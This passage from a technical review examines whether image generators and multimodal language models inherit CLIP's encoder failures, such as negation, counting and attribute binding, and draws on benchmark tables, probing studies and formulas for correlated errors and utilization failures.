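Bommasani and colleagues tested the hypothesis on CLIP with two tasks, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces in photos of celebrities. As predicted, linear probes on frozen CLIP vectors failed together more than fine-tuned CLIP models did. But models trained from scratch, with no shared encoder, failed together the most. The researchers suspect that these models learned peculiarities of the celebrity photos, which were their only training data.

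Choi and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They froze 11 encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2 models, and trained four small networks on each encoder's features to outline structures such as polyps in medical images. The four networks differed only in their random seeds. Across five tasks, the per-image accuracies of two networks had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 if the networks shared an encoder or used two closely related DINOv2 encoders, and 0.23 to 0.68 otherwise.

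Unfreezing the encoders narrowed this gap, but not in the way one might hope. On one of the eye-scan tasks, the correlation within the first group stayed at 0.87, while the correlation between different encoders rose from 0.31 to 0.66. The models had all trained on the same scans, which may have made them more alike. Choi and colleagues also estimate how many independent models a group of *M* is worth when their failures have an average correlation of ρ:

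$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Four models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.6 models with independent errors. On that task, four models with different encoders were equivalent to 2.4 independent models before fine-tuning and 1.6 after it. Using several encoders therefore gives less protection than using the same number of independent models would.

#### Hard inputs or shared flaws?

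Systems can fail on the same inputs simply because those inputs are hard. Suppose half of all inputs never cause errors and the other half cause them 20% of the time. Two unrelated products would each be wrong 10% of the time, but they would fail together on 2% of inputs instead of 1%, so *H* would be 2 even though they share no components. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) accounted for the difficulty of each question, much of the excess agreement that earlier studies had found among language models disappeared.

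But this correction can hide a real monoculture. It estimates difficulty from the models' own errors, so if every model has the same flaw, the affected questions just look hard. Jo and colleagues found correlations among OpenAI's models only after they added models from other companies to the analysis. Similarly, if every product in a comparison uses CLIP, negation could look like a hard problem, although people find it easy.

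Choi and colleagues reduced this risk by estimating each image's difficulty from some families of encoders and testing the others. The extra similarity between networks that share an encoder remained on every task, so difficulty measured this way doesn't explain it.

Some newer generators have replaced CLIP with language models from the Qwen family. These generators may come to share other blind spots instead of CLIP's, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or were larger.

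## Do image and video generators inherit the text encoder's failures?

Generators that use CLIP's text encoder often draw the wrong picture for prompts that the encoder confuses, such as "a shelf with few books". But generators with other text encoders get many of the same prompts wrong, so CLIP can't be the only cause. To help estimate CLIP's share of the errors, some researchers swap the text encoder and train the rest of the generator in the same way. Others change CLIP's text vectors and leave the image network unchanged.

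### How the prompt reaches the picture

Stable Diffusion and most later generators work on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate network can turn back into pixels. During training, a program adds random noise ε to the latent of a captioned image, and the image network has to predict that noise. The training objective, as given by Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, is to minimise

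$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent, *t* is the noise level, *c* stands for the text vectors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the network removes part of the predicted noise at each step.

In Stable Diffusion, the text enters every step through cross-attention. Each position in the latent has a query vector *q*, and each text token has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, both computed from its text vector. The position receives a weighted sum of the values:

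$$\sum_j a_j v_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *d* is the length of the keys. The position therefore draws mostly on tokens whose keys match its query. With the prompt "a green bench and a red car", the part of the latent that is becoming a car should draw on "red" and "car". If the car comes out green, the encoder may have mixed "green" into the vector for "car", or the image network may have drawn on "green" in the wrong place. A better text encoder would directly fix only the first of these errors.

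Newer designs often put text and image tokens into one sequence and let them attend to each other. Some, including Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, also add a pooled text vector to the noise-level vector and use the sum to rescale the values inside each layer. In OpenAI's DALL-E 2 (2022), one network predicted a CLIP image vector from the caption and a second generated the picture from that vector, so the image encoder's blind spots could affect the result too.

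Most generators also strengthen the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it (∅), and the program extrapolates from the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

If *w* is 7, any difference between the predictions for "few books" and "many books" becomes seven times as large. So even a small gap between two text vectors can change the picture, if the network has learned to respond to it.

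#### Which text vectors matter

Stable Diffusion receives a vector for every token, but this may not protect it from the weaknesses of CLIP's pooled vector. The software fills short prompts up to 77 tokens with padding, and the padding vectors also affect the picture. *Magnet* (2024) took a prompt with a colour and replaced some of its vectors with those from the same prompt without the colour. It did this for the object's word, for the end-of-text marker and padding, and for all of them together. The results suggest that the end-of-text and padding vectors significantly affect an object's attributes. CLIP makes its pooled vector from the end-of-text vector, so a generator that receives every token's vector may still rely on the part of CLIP's output that MultiMon compares.

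Abbasi and colleagues also report that the order of objects in a prompt affects how prominent they are in Stable Diffusion's images. This is consistent with the text encoder's bias toward the first object. But the image network learned from captions that tend to mention the main object early, so it could have learned the same bias independently of the encoder.

### MultiMon's test on generators

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* tested whether pairs of prompts with nearly the same CLIP vector lead to wrong pictures. It compared 100 such pairs, generated with MultiMon, with 100 baseline pairs. The baseline used the same steps, except that GPT-4 received random pairs of COCO captions instead of pairs that CLIP confuses.

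For each pair of prompts, the MultiMon researchers randomly chose Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1, and generated one image per prompt. Two of the researchers labelled all 400 images without knowing which came from MultiMon's pairs and which from the baseline pairs. They saw one image at a time with both prompts and decided whether it matched the first, the second or neither. A pair failed if at least one of its images got the wrong label, which happened for 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline pairs.

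The share of wrong images is lower than the share of failed pairs if most failed pairs contain only one wrong image. If all of them did, 40% of the images for MultiMon's prompts would be wrong, compared with about 10% for the baseline. If the two images in a pair failed independently, the figures would be 55% and 11%.

The team also published examples from other kinds of generator. VideoFusion, a text-to-video system, showed a spinning turbine for "a wind turbine at rest". A still image might not have revealed this error, because it may look the same whether or not the blades are turning. In another VideoFusion video, a car failed to stop at a red light. Shap-E, which makes 3D objects, put eight chairs around a table instead of four and drew a stop sign for "a yield sign". The team chose these examples because the output was wrong, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

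#### How much of this comes from CLIP?

The generators drew both pictures correctly for a fifth of the pairs, so the paper's conclusion that they "cannot overcome the failures of CLIP embeddings" is too strong. The paper also acknowledges in its appendix that a generator could in principle use the small difference between two CLIP vectors.

The baseline doesn't isolate CLIP's contribution either. One baseline pair was "A woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "A beautiful landscape painting on a wall", which describe clearly different scenes. MultiMon's pairs often differ only in a number or a "not", which might be harder for any generator to draw. The failure rate rose with CLIP similarity, but captions with more similar vectors may also have subtler differences in meaning. A better control would use pairs that are just as hard to draw but have clearly different CLIP vectors.

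Midjourney adds another uncertainty because it doesn't disclose its text encoder. The paper says only that all the tested systems "(likely)" rely on CLIP.

The MultiMon paper's appendix tests two generators that don't use CLIP: DeepFloyd, which uses T5, and DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary encoder. On 27 prompts taken from the paper's figures, DeepFloyd failed on 70.8% and DALL-E 3 on 69.3%. The paper presents this as encouraging evidence that MultiMon's failures transfer to other systems, but it is also evidence against CLIP as the main cause. The prompts are probably harder than average, since they came from examples that other generators had got wrong. Still, if CLIP's vectors were the main problem, generators without them should have drawn most of these prompts correctly.

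Some errors seem to depend on the encoder. MultiMon, run on T5 instead of CLIP, found eight patterns of failure, including negation and swapped roles. In the two new patterns, T5 confused pronouns such as "he" and "they", and times of day. In the published examples, the T5-based DeepFloyd failed on "a campfire during the day" and "they are eating apples", while the CLIP-based Stable Diffusion XL drew both correctly. These examples are hand-picked, but they are consistent with a generator inheriting some errors from its own encoder.

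### Changing only the text encoder

Google compared CLIP with T5 in 2022 while developing Imagen, one of the first large generators to use T5. The two encoders did about equally well on COCO captions, but people preferred the T5 version's images on a set of harder prompts.

In a larger comparison, *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 generators with the Stable Diffusion 2 design on the same 46 million image-text pairs, using 12 text encoders. They scored images for 1,600 prompts with VQAScore, in which a multimodal language model, here GPT-4o, estimates the probability that an image matches its prompt.

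These are the scores for four of the encoders. Mistral is a general language model, and bge-Gemma2 is a language model fine-tuned to produce text embeddings. For both, the generator received an average of the vectors from all layers.

| Skill | CLIP | T5 | Mistral | bge-Gemma2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 0.731 | 0.809 | 0.837 | 0.846 |
| Attributes | 0.612 | 0.737 | 0.774 | 0.787 |
| Spatial relations | 0.608 | 0.741 | 0.780 | 0.782 |
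| Counting | 0.529 | 0.677 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Comparison | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.776 |
| Telling similar objects apart | 0.425 | 0.675 | 0.706 | 0.744 |
| Negation | 0.480 | 0.599 | 0.630 | 0.712 |
| All prompts | 0.622 | 0.741 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

The choice of encoder matters, and CLIP scores lowest on every skill. It trails T5 by 0.078 on scenes but by 0.250 on telling similar objects apart, which requires linking each description to the right object. On negation, the gap is 0.119, the same as across all prompts. Negation is also T5's worst skill, so CLIP's particular trouble with "not" explains only part of the generators' low scores.

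This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of contrastive training, because the encoders also differ in size. The CLIP encoder has 354 million parameters and the T5 encoder has 4.7 billion. Wang and colleagues also had a language model lengthen the prompts, which puts CLIP at a disadvantage because it accepts only 77 tokens. Size alone doesn't explain the results, though, since one embedding model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.482 overall, well below CLIP.

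Which of the text encoder's layers the generator uses also matters. With Mistral as the encoder, the overall score was 0.675 using only the last layer and 0.769 using all layers. That difference is almost as large as the one between CLIP and T5.

#### Results in CLIP's favour

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) at Apple got a different result in *DiT-Air*. They trained generators on 1.5 billion image-text pairs and tested them on GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions. The score was 0.704 with Apple's own CLIP model, 0.653 with T5 and 0.726 with a language model. CLIP beat both on T2I-CompBench, another test of composition. Apple's CLIP model lets each word draw on the words after it as well as those before it, which worked better than the usual one-way design.

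GenEval's short prompts fit within CLIP's limit, which may partly explain why CLIP did better here than in Wang and colleagues' tests. *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) also reports that T5 and a multilingual CLIP performed similarly on automatic benchmarks, and its generator uses CLIP.

Later training can matter more than the choice between these encoders. Apple's largest model initially scored 71.1% on GenEval. Training at a higher resolution, fine-tuning on selected images and then training against a model of human preferences raised its score to 82.9%. A smaller version with CLIP as its only text encoder reached 78.4%. In the same comparison, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 74.5% and one version of FLUX.1 scored 66.7%, although both use T5 as well as CLIP.

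Zeng and colleagues found that a modern CLIP-style encoder was the weakest of those they compared, even after they enlarged the adapter, the layers that connect the encoder to the image network. They also found that some of the benefit of using several encoders came from the extra adapter layers. When they fed the generator two copies of the same T5Gemma vectors through separate adapters, its score for drawing long texts rose from 0.211 to 0.309, and using a single larger adapter instead raised it to 0.414.

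Prompt length had an even larger effect. One of the generators, trained only on long captions, scored 0.17 on GenEval's short prompts. Repeating each prompt 12 times raised the score to 0.49, and having a language model expand the prompts raised it to 0.73. The text encoder was the same throughout, so a low score on counting or binding doesn't by itself point to a weak encoder.

### Repairing CLIP's vectors

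Zarei and colleagues tested whether the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can draw the right picture when it gets better text vectors. For each prompt, such as "a red book and a yellow table", they collected images with the correct colours. They then kept the image network frozen and adjusted the prompt's text vectors to improve the noise prediction for those images.

The new vectors raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.75 for colours, from 0.43 to 0.73 for textures and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shapes. A question-answering model produced the scores by checking each object and its attribute. The image network could therefore correctly draw many scenes that it got wrong with CLIP's original vectors.

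A better text encoder might not achieve the same scores. The adjusted vectors for one prompt contain about 59,000 numbers, enough to store details of the target images that no encoder could work out from the words. The target images were also selected as the top 30 of 210 on the same kind of score used to measure the improvement.

A more practical repair is a linear map that combines each token's vector with those of its neighbours. Zarei and colleagues trained it once and used it on every prompt, again without changing the encoder or the image network. These are its colour scores on T2I-CompBench:

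| Generator | Text encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | CLIP | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5 and CLIP | 0.82 | 0.82 |

People also preferred the repaired images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, choosing them in 52% of comparisons and the originals in 35%. Using the map only in the early steps (noise levels 1,000 to 800) worked about as well as using it throughout. A picture's layout forms early, so better vectors help most then.

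The map helped PixArt-α about as much as it helped Stable Diffusion 1.4, although PixArt-α has no CLIP encoder. This suggests that the map mainly adapts the text vectors to what the image network can use, rather than correcting a fault found only in CLIP. The size of the image network also matters. DeepFloyd scored 0.60 on colours with its full-size first stage and 0.44 with a smaller one, although both versions used T5.

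Zarei and colleagues found a fault in CLIP's last layer. In 66% of the colour prompts, the vector for the second object drew more on the first object's colour than on the second's. The same happened in 1.5% of the prompts with the language model Llama 3. But when they changed CLIP's attention to reduce these errors, the colour score improved by only about 3%. They therefore consider the fault a minor cause of the image generator's failures.

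*ORCA* (2026) similarly argues that the text vectors contain the information but that it isn't aligned with what the image network needs. It notes that errors in binding, spatial relations and counting persist in generators that use T5 alongside CLIP. Its training method brings the image network's internal vectors closer to those of a frozen image encoder. This improved GenEval scores, most on attributes, spatial relations and prompts with several objects. The best reported score was only 0.291, so the result comes from generators that are still weak at these tasks.

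Replacing CLIP with a version trained to handle negation helped much less. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (*NegT2IBench*, 2026) tried this in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. This fits the MultiMon team's warning that most systems would need retraining after CLIP is repaired.

### What current generators still get wrong

FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and other recent generators have replaced CLIP with language models, and *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that some newer generators use multimodal language models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still combines T5 with CLIP, and HiDream-I1 also uses several encoders. Video generators have moved away from CLIP too. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists Latte, Open-Sora and SimDA among those that adopted T5.

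In 2023, image generators often put colours on the wrong objects, but they now do so much less often in simple prompts. The T2I-CompBench score for colours rose from 0.38 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.82 with Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. GenEval's overall score rose from 55% for Stable Diffusion XL to 82.9% for Apple's model in 2025. That average includes counting but doesn't show how much counting improved. The 2026 benchmarks described here focus on negation and don't directly test whether generators distinguish "few" from "many", or a girl pushing a boy from a boy pushing a girl.

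Negation is still a common problem for image generators. Elfatairy and colleagues tested eleven generator versions, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5, on 4,800 prompts. They compared prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", and required the cup to appear in both images so that a generator couldn't pass by leaving it out. Separate programs detected the objects, measured their positions and checked their colours. On 600 images labelled by people, the programs' results matched the majority label slightly more often than a single annotator's did.

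Nine of the eleven versions did worse with one negated statement than with one positive statement. Accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. A generator that ignored "non-red" and picked one of the benchmark's ten colours at random would avoid red 90% of the time, so naming the colour must often cause a generator to use it. For 41.5% of all failed statements, the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

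Image generators also struggle with spatial relations in prompts without negation. When a prompt asked for one object to be near to or far from another, the images were correct 45.8% of the time. With "not near" or "not far from", accuracy was almost the same, at 43.2%. For prompts with two positive and two negated statements, no generator exceeded 8.4% accuracy.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested how image generators handle negation on a larger scale, with over 900,000 images. For each pair of prompts, such as a desk with and without a lamp, three programs estimate how clearly the lamp appears in each image. The sensitivity score is the median estimate for the positive prompt minus the median for the negated one. A score of 1 means the lamp clearly appears only when requested, and 0 means the negation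 makes no difference.

The open models FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 all scored 0.038 or less. Only Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses CLIP, so replacing CLIP with a language model hasn't been enough to solve the problem. The closed commercial systems GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09 on the same prompts, but their makers don't publish enough about the designs to explain this lead. Zeng and colleagues' rewriting of short prompts suggests that a language model could help by turning "a desk without a lamp" into a description that never mentions a lamp.

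The scores probably exaggerate how often negation fails. The programs gave requested objects an average of about 0.64, so even a generator that always left out the unwanted object could not reach 1. One of the three programs is CLIP, though Gautam and colleagues limit its trouble with negation by asking it only about positive descriptions such as "lit lamp". The generators clearly showed the unwanted thing under both prompts in 8% to 19% of cases and only partly suppressed it in another 9% to 25%. In most of the remaining cases, the requested thing was too faint to judge clearly. A blinded study with nine annotators also found that unwanted things often remained and that generators almost never reversed the two prompts.

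## Do multimodal language models inherit the image encoder's failures?

Multimodal language models built on CLIP repeat some of its errors and avoid others. When one photo shows a mug to the left of a table and another shows it to the right, CLIP almost never matches both photos to the right captions. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder with the same weights, gets 93% of such pairs right. But on a broader set of simple questions about images that CLIP confuses with each other, LLaVA-1.5 did no better than guessing when researchers first tested it.

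### How the picture reaches the language model

In the usual design, a connector passes the image encoder's patch tokens on to the language model. Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?*, give the formula for a common two-layer connector:

$$C(x)=W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

*x* is one patch token, the matrices *W* and vectors *b* are learned in training, and GELU is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry. This connector processes each patch token separately, so it can't combine information from different parts of the picture. The system then places the converted patch tokens before the vectors for the user's question, and the language model writes the answer from the whole sequence. Developers typically freeze the encoder and train the connector and language model on questions and answers about images.

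In most of these models, each vector can draw only on the vectors before it. The image comes first, so its vectors don't depend on the question, but the question's vectors can draw on any image patch. If the user asks about a mug, the model can rely mainly on the patches that show it. CLIP, by contrast, has to condense the image into one vector without access to the text.

An error can arise in the encoder, the connector or the language model. In a utilization failure, the model has the visual evidence for the right answer but still answers wrongly.

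### The case for inheritance

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to models that use it. They tested such models on MMVP, their set of 300 questions about 150 CLIP-blind image pairs. A model answers the same two-choice question about both images in a pair, such as whether a needle points up or down, and gets a point only if both answers are right, so guessing gives 25%.

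OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right, LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7% and the original LLaVA got 6.0%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would get about 92% of the pairs right, still far more than any model.

GPT-4V scored 40.3% when Tong and colleagues swapped the order of the two options, and 37.3% when they relabelled the options with numbers. They took these stable scores as a sign that the fault lies in the image encoder. The test shows that the format of the options hardly matters, but a language model that didn't use the relevant patch tokens would probably get stable scores too.

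Their other evidence is a correlation. They sorted the questions into the nine visual patterns described earlier and compared each model's accuracy on the patterns with CLIP's. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated here with the standard formula for nine data points:

| Model | MMVP pairs correct | Correlation with CLIP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7% | 0.87 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
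| InstructBLIP | 16.7% | 0.71 | 0.09 to 0.93 |
| Bard | 19.0% | 0.79 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| Gemini | 40.7% | 0.72 | 0.11 to 0.94 |
| GPT-4V | 38.7% | 0.31 | −0.45 to 0.81 |

With only nine patterns, the intervals are very wide. CLIP's accuracy on each pattern is also uncertain, because it was measured on only 15 image pairs. The result for LLaVA-1.5 is fairly good evidence that the same patterns are hard for it as for CLIP, but the data can't establish that GPT-4V differs from the others.

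Even a firm correlation wouldn't show that a model inherited its errors from CLIP. Colour may be easy and orientation hard for many kinds of encoder, perhaps because captions mention colour more often. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP use CLIP, but Google didn't disclose Bard's encoder, and Bard's correlation is higher than InstructBLIP's. The case for inheritance would be stronger if the models had also been tested on equally subtle questions about images that CLIP separates well, and had done much better on them.

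### Adding a second encoder

If CLIP drops details that DINOv2 keeps, adding DINOv2's features should help. Tong and colleagues first tried this with the original LLaVA by replacing each patch token with a weighted average of the two encoders' tokens. They measured the effect on MMVP and on a test of how well the model follows instructions:

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
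| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Increasing DINOv2's share of the averaged tokens improved accuracy on MMVP until the share reached 75%, but made the model steadily worse at following instructions. A second design gave each encoder its own connector and alternated the two sets of tokens instead of averaging them. At the higher of two image resolutions, this raised LLaVA-1.5's score on MMVP from 24.7% to 31.3%, a gain of ten pairs, and doubled the number of image tokens to 1,152. Accuracy on questions about text in images fell from 61.3% to 58.7%, and the score on a general benchmark fell from 67.7% to 65.4%.

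These modest gains suggest that CLIP's vectors aren't the only problem. The researchers selected the MMVP pairs using DINOv2, which places the two images in each pair far apart. Yet with DINOv2 as its only encoder, LLaVA got just 13.4% of the pairs right. One possible reason is that DINOv2 was trained without captions, so the connector had to learn from a relatively small dataset how DINOv2's features relate to words.

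Li and colleagues got a similar gain without a second encoder. For each word of the answer, their program computes the language model's scores with the image, $\ell_c$, and without it, $\ell_u$. Unless the model is already confident, the program adds a multiple of $\ell_c-\ell_u$ to $\ell_c$, which favours words that the image makes more likely. Classifier-free guidance in image generators works in much the same way. LLaVA-1.5 gained about 6 points on MMVP with this method, so at least some of its errors came from giving the image too little weight.

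### The same encoder with and without a language model

Li and colleagues also compared CLIP directly with models that use its frozen image encoder. To give LLaVA-1.5 the same matching task as CLIP, they asked it whether the image showed what a caption described and used the probability of "yes" as the score. A pair counts only if both matches are right, so guessing gives 25% on every test:

| Test | CLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
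|---|---|---|
| What's Up, left or right of furniture | 1.9% | 93.2% |
| What's Up, on or under furniture | 23.3% | 52.4% |
| What's Up, second set, left or right | 10.8% | 97.1% |
| What's Up, second set, in front or behind | 7.8% | 52.9% |
| Winoground | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| MMVP, with questions turned into captions | 14.0% | 36.0% |

The first row suggests that the encoder preserves the difference between left and right. Each caption fits one of the two photos, so the language model can't get both right from the text alone, and the patch tokens must contain the information.

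LLaVA-1.5 also did well on questions about the relative position of two objects in ordinary photos, getting 88.9% right on photos from COCO and 95.2% on photos from GQA. CLIP got 51.1% and 49.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary photos are a useful check because the What's Up photos could be unusually easy, since the position of the smaller object in the frame usually gives the answer.

The 36.0% on MMVP isn't directly comparable with Tong and colleagues' 24.7%, because Li and colleagues used a smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, rewrote the questions and corrected some labels. On the same rewritten test, a model that combines CLIP with Llama 3 reached 50.0%, which means it still made at least one error on half the pairs.

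#### Why does LLaVA do better?

Training data alone doesn't explain the difference, since fine-tuning CLIP on LLaVA's data left it at chance in telling left from right. When Li and colleagues unfroze SigLIP's image encoder, its score on the left-right pairs rose only from 1.9% to 2.9%, or to 3.9% with hard negatives.

They then tested how much the patch tokens matter by retraining LLaVA-1.5 with a method that takes less compute because it adjusts only small added matrices. This version got 68.9% of the left-right pairs right with all the patch tokens, but 8.7% with only the class token, from which CLIP makes its pooled vector. Its score for "on" and "under" also fell, from 52.4% to 8.7%.

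Patch tokens help, but the 8.7% doesn't prove that the class token lacks information about left and right. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's linear probes recovered it from the pooled vectors of such photos. The language model may not have learned to use that information when it received the whole image as a single token.

Next, Li and colleagues gave CLIP some of LLaVA's advantages. They trained small layers on top of the frozen encoders and compared captions with an average of the patch tokens. These are the scores on the left-right pairs:

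| Version of CLIP | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Original, one pooled vector | 1.9% |
| Average of patch tokens | 9.7% |
| The same, with added position information | 22.3% |
| The same, with several text tokens | 0.0% |
| With position information and a text encoder made from Llama 3 | 10.7% |

Position information helped, but no version beat the 25% expected from guessing. A stronger text encoder wasn't enough either, so a better representation of the caption doesn't fully explain LLaVA's advantage.

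In the last experiment, Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 itself into an encoder by training it with a contrastive loss and using the last token's vector as the embedding. They compared images with captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. The model got 95.1% of the pairs right when the image prompt included a question, such as whether the mug was to the left or right of the table, and none when it didn't. On MMVP, removing the question lowered the score from 30.0% to 9.3%.

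Cosine similarity and contrastive training therefore don't prevent a model from distinguishing left from right. The model succeeded here because the question could influence which visual information went into the image's vector. A search engine can't easily do this, because it computes its image vectors before it receives a query. The result also depended on the wording of the questions, and the researchers used the ones that worked best.

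### When the evidence is there but the answer is wrong

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how many errors are utilization failures. They asked two models multiple-choice questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a crowded photo, such as the colour of a traffic light. The models were LLaVA-1.6-7B, which uses CLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose developers trained their own image encoder. LLaVA answered 39.2% of the questions wrong.

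#### How the probe works

A language model's last step converts a vector into a score for every word or word piece it can write. Veikherman and colleagues applied this step early, to the vectors of the image patches at each layer of the language model. For example, if a traffic light is red and one patch's vector gives "red" a higher score than nine of the ten other colours, that patch gets 0.9. Their probe averages these values over the patches that cover the object, which gives one number per layer. A simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, then uses the numbers from all layers to detect evidence for "red".

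A second probe uses the model's attention to check whether the model has located the object. The evidence counts as present only if both probes find it. Together, the probes scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The image comes before the question in both models, so the patch vectors that the first probe reads can't have picked up the answer from the list of options.

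The probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that both models are limited mainly by their failure to use this evidence.

#### The lower bounds

The probes make mistakes, so the team also calculated how low the true shares could be. They added moderate noise to the object in each image and ran the probes again. Let *m* be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence in the original image, and $m_{\text{noise}}$ the share after adding noise. The share of utilization failures, μ, then satisfies

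$$\mu\ge 1-\frac{m}{m_{\text{noise}}}$$

The bound assumes that when the evidence is truly missing, the probes detect none at least as often as they do on the noisy images. The evidence is missing in a share 1 − μ of the errors, so *m* must be at least (1 − μ) × $m_{\text{noise}}$, which means μ is at least 1 − $m/m_{\text{noise}}$. For LLaVA, *m* is 15.6%. If the probes found no evidence in about 69% of the noisy images, the bound would be 1 − 0.156/0.69, or about 77%. The reported lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

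The assumption could fail for objects with a typical colour. If the encoder registers a fire engine but not its colour, "red" may still rank high because fire engines are usually red. Noise removes this clue because it hides the fire engine too. The probes would then falsely find evidence of the colour more often when the encoder has missed it than they do on the noisy images, so the true share of utilization failures could be below the bound.

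The labels may also account for some of the utilization failures. To simplify the data, the team counted "off white" as gray and "beige" as white, so a model that calls an off-white wall white is marked wrong. The first probe was trained on these labels, so it may predict "gray" for the same wall, and a disagreement about color names would then be counted as a utilization failure.

#### Can the model be made to use the evidence?

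Veikherman and colleagues also increased every text token's attention to the patches showing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others, which supports the distinction between the two kinds. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong. The method requires knowing where the object is, so it is more a test of the explanation than a practical repair. About three quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained, and the experiment doesn't show what would fix them.

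The study covers only two models and three kinds of attribute. OpenAI's CLIP did better on colour than on any other pattern in MMVP-VLM, so a high share of utilization failures is less surprising there. The probe can't yet test counting or relations between objects, where CLIP is much weaker. Because Qwen's encoder isn't CLIP, only the figure for LLaVA is evidence about errors inherited from CLIP.

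### Where information gets lost

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, followed the information through the system. They trained linear probes on the output of the encoder and of the connector, and compared them with the model's written answers. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5:

| Task | Guessing | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Written answer |
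|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 6.6% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.2% |
| Dog breeds | 6.6% | 91.9% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
| Bird species | 6.6% | 92.2% | 87.3% | 34.6% |
| Counting one to four objects | 25% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 25% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

For dog breeds, nearly all of the loss occurs after the connector. CLIP got 84% right by comparing photos with the breeds' names, so the language model fails at a task its encoder does well. Only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds, which may explain why it hasn't learned to connect the image features with the names. In the related LLaVA-NeXT, replacing a 7-billion-parameter language model with a 34-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 31.0% to 49.4%, still far below the encoder probe's 91.0%.

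The comparison favours the probes somewhat, because they were trained on labelled examples of each task and LLaVA wasn't. But Chandhok and colleagues also trained a probe on the language model's output, and it recognised only 25.9% of the dog breeds. The problem is therefore not just how LLaVA phrases its answers.

They read the last row differently and blame CLIP for losing spatial information. But the written answers scored higher than the probe, and Vicuna, LLaVA's language model, scored only 25.6% without the image, so some positional information that the probe missed must have reached LLaVA from the encoder. The researchers averaged the patch tokens before probing, which can hide where each object was. Like Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's probes on cut-out objects, the probe also had no input indicating which object the question was about.

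*Blinded by Language* reports similar losses in recognising objects, with multimodal models 10% to 15% less accurate than their own image encoders. It attributes part of the gap to evaluation, because a model can recognise an object but lose points for answering in the wrong format. Unlike Chandhok and colleagues, it finds that language models improve counting. The choice of comparison may explain the difference. In Chandhok and colleagues' results, LLaVA scores 81.0% on counting, which is below the probe's 93.0% but well above the 49.0% CLIP gets by matching images with captions.

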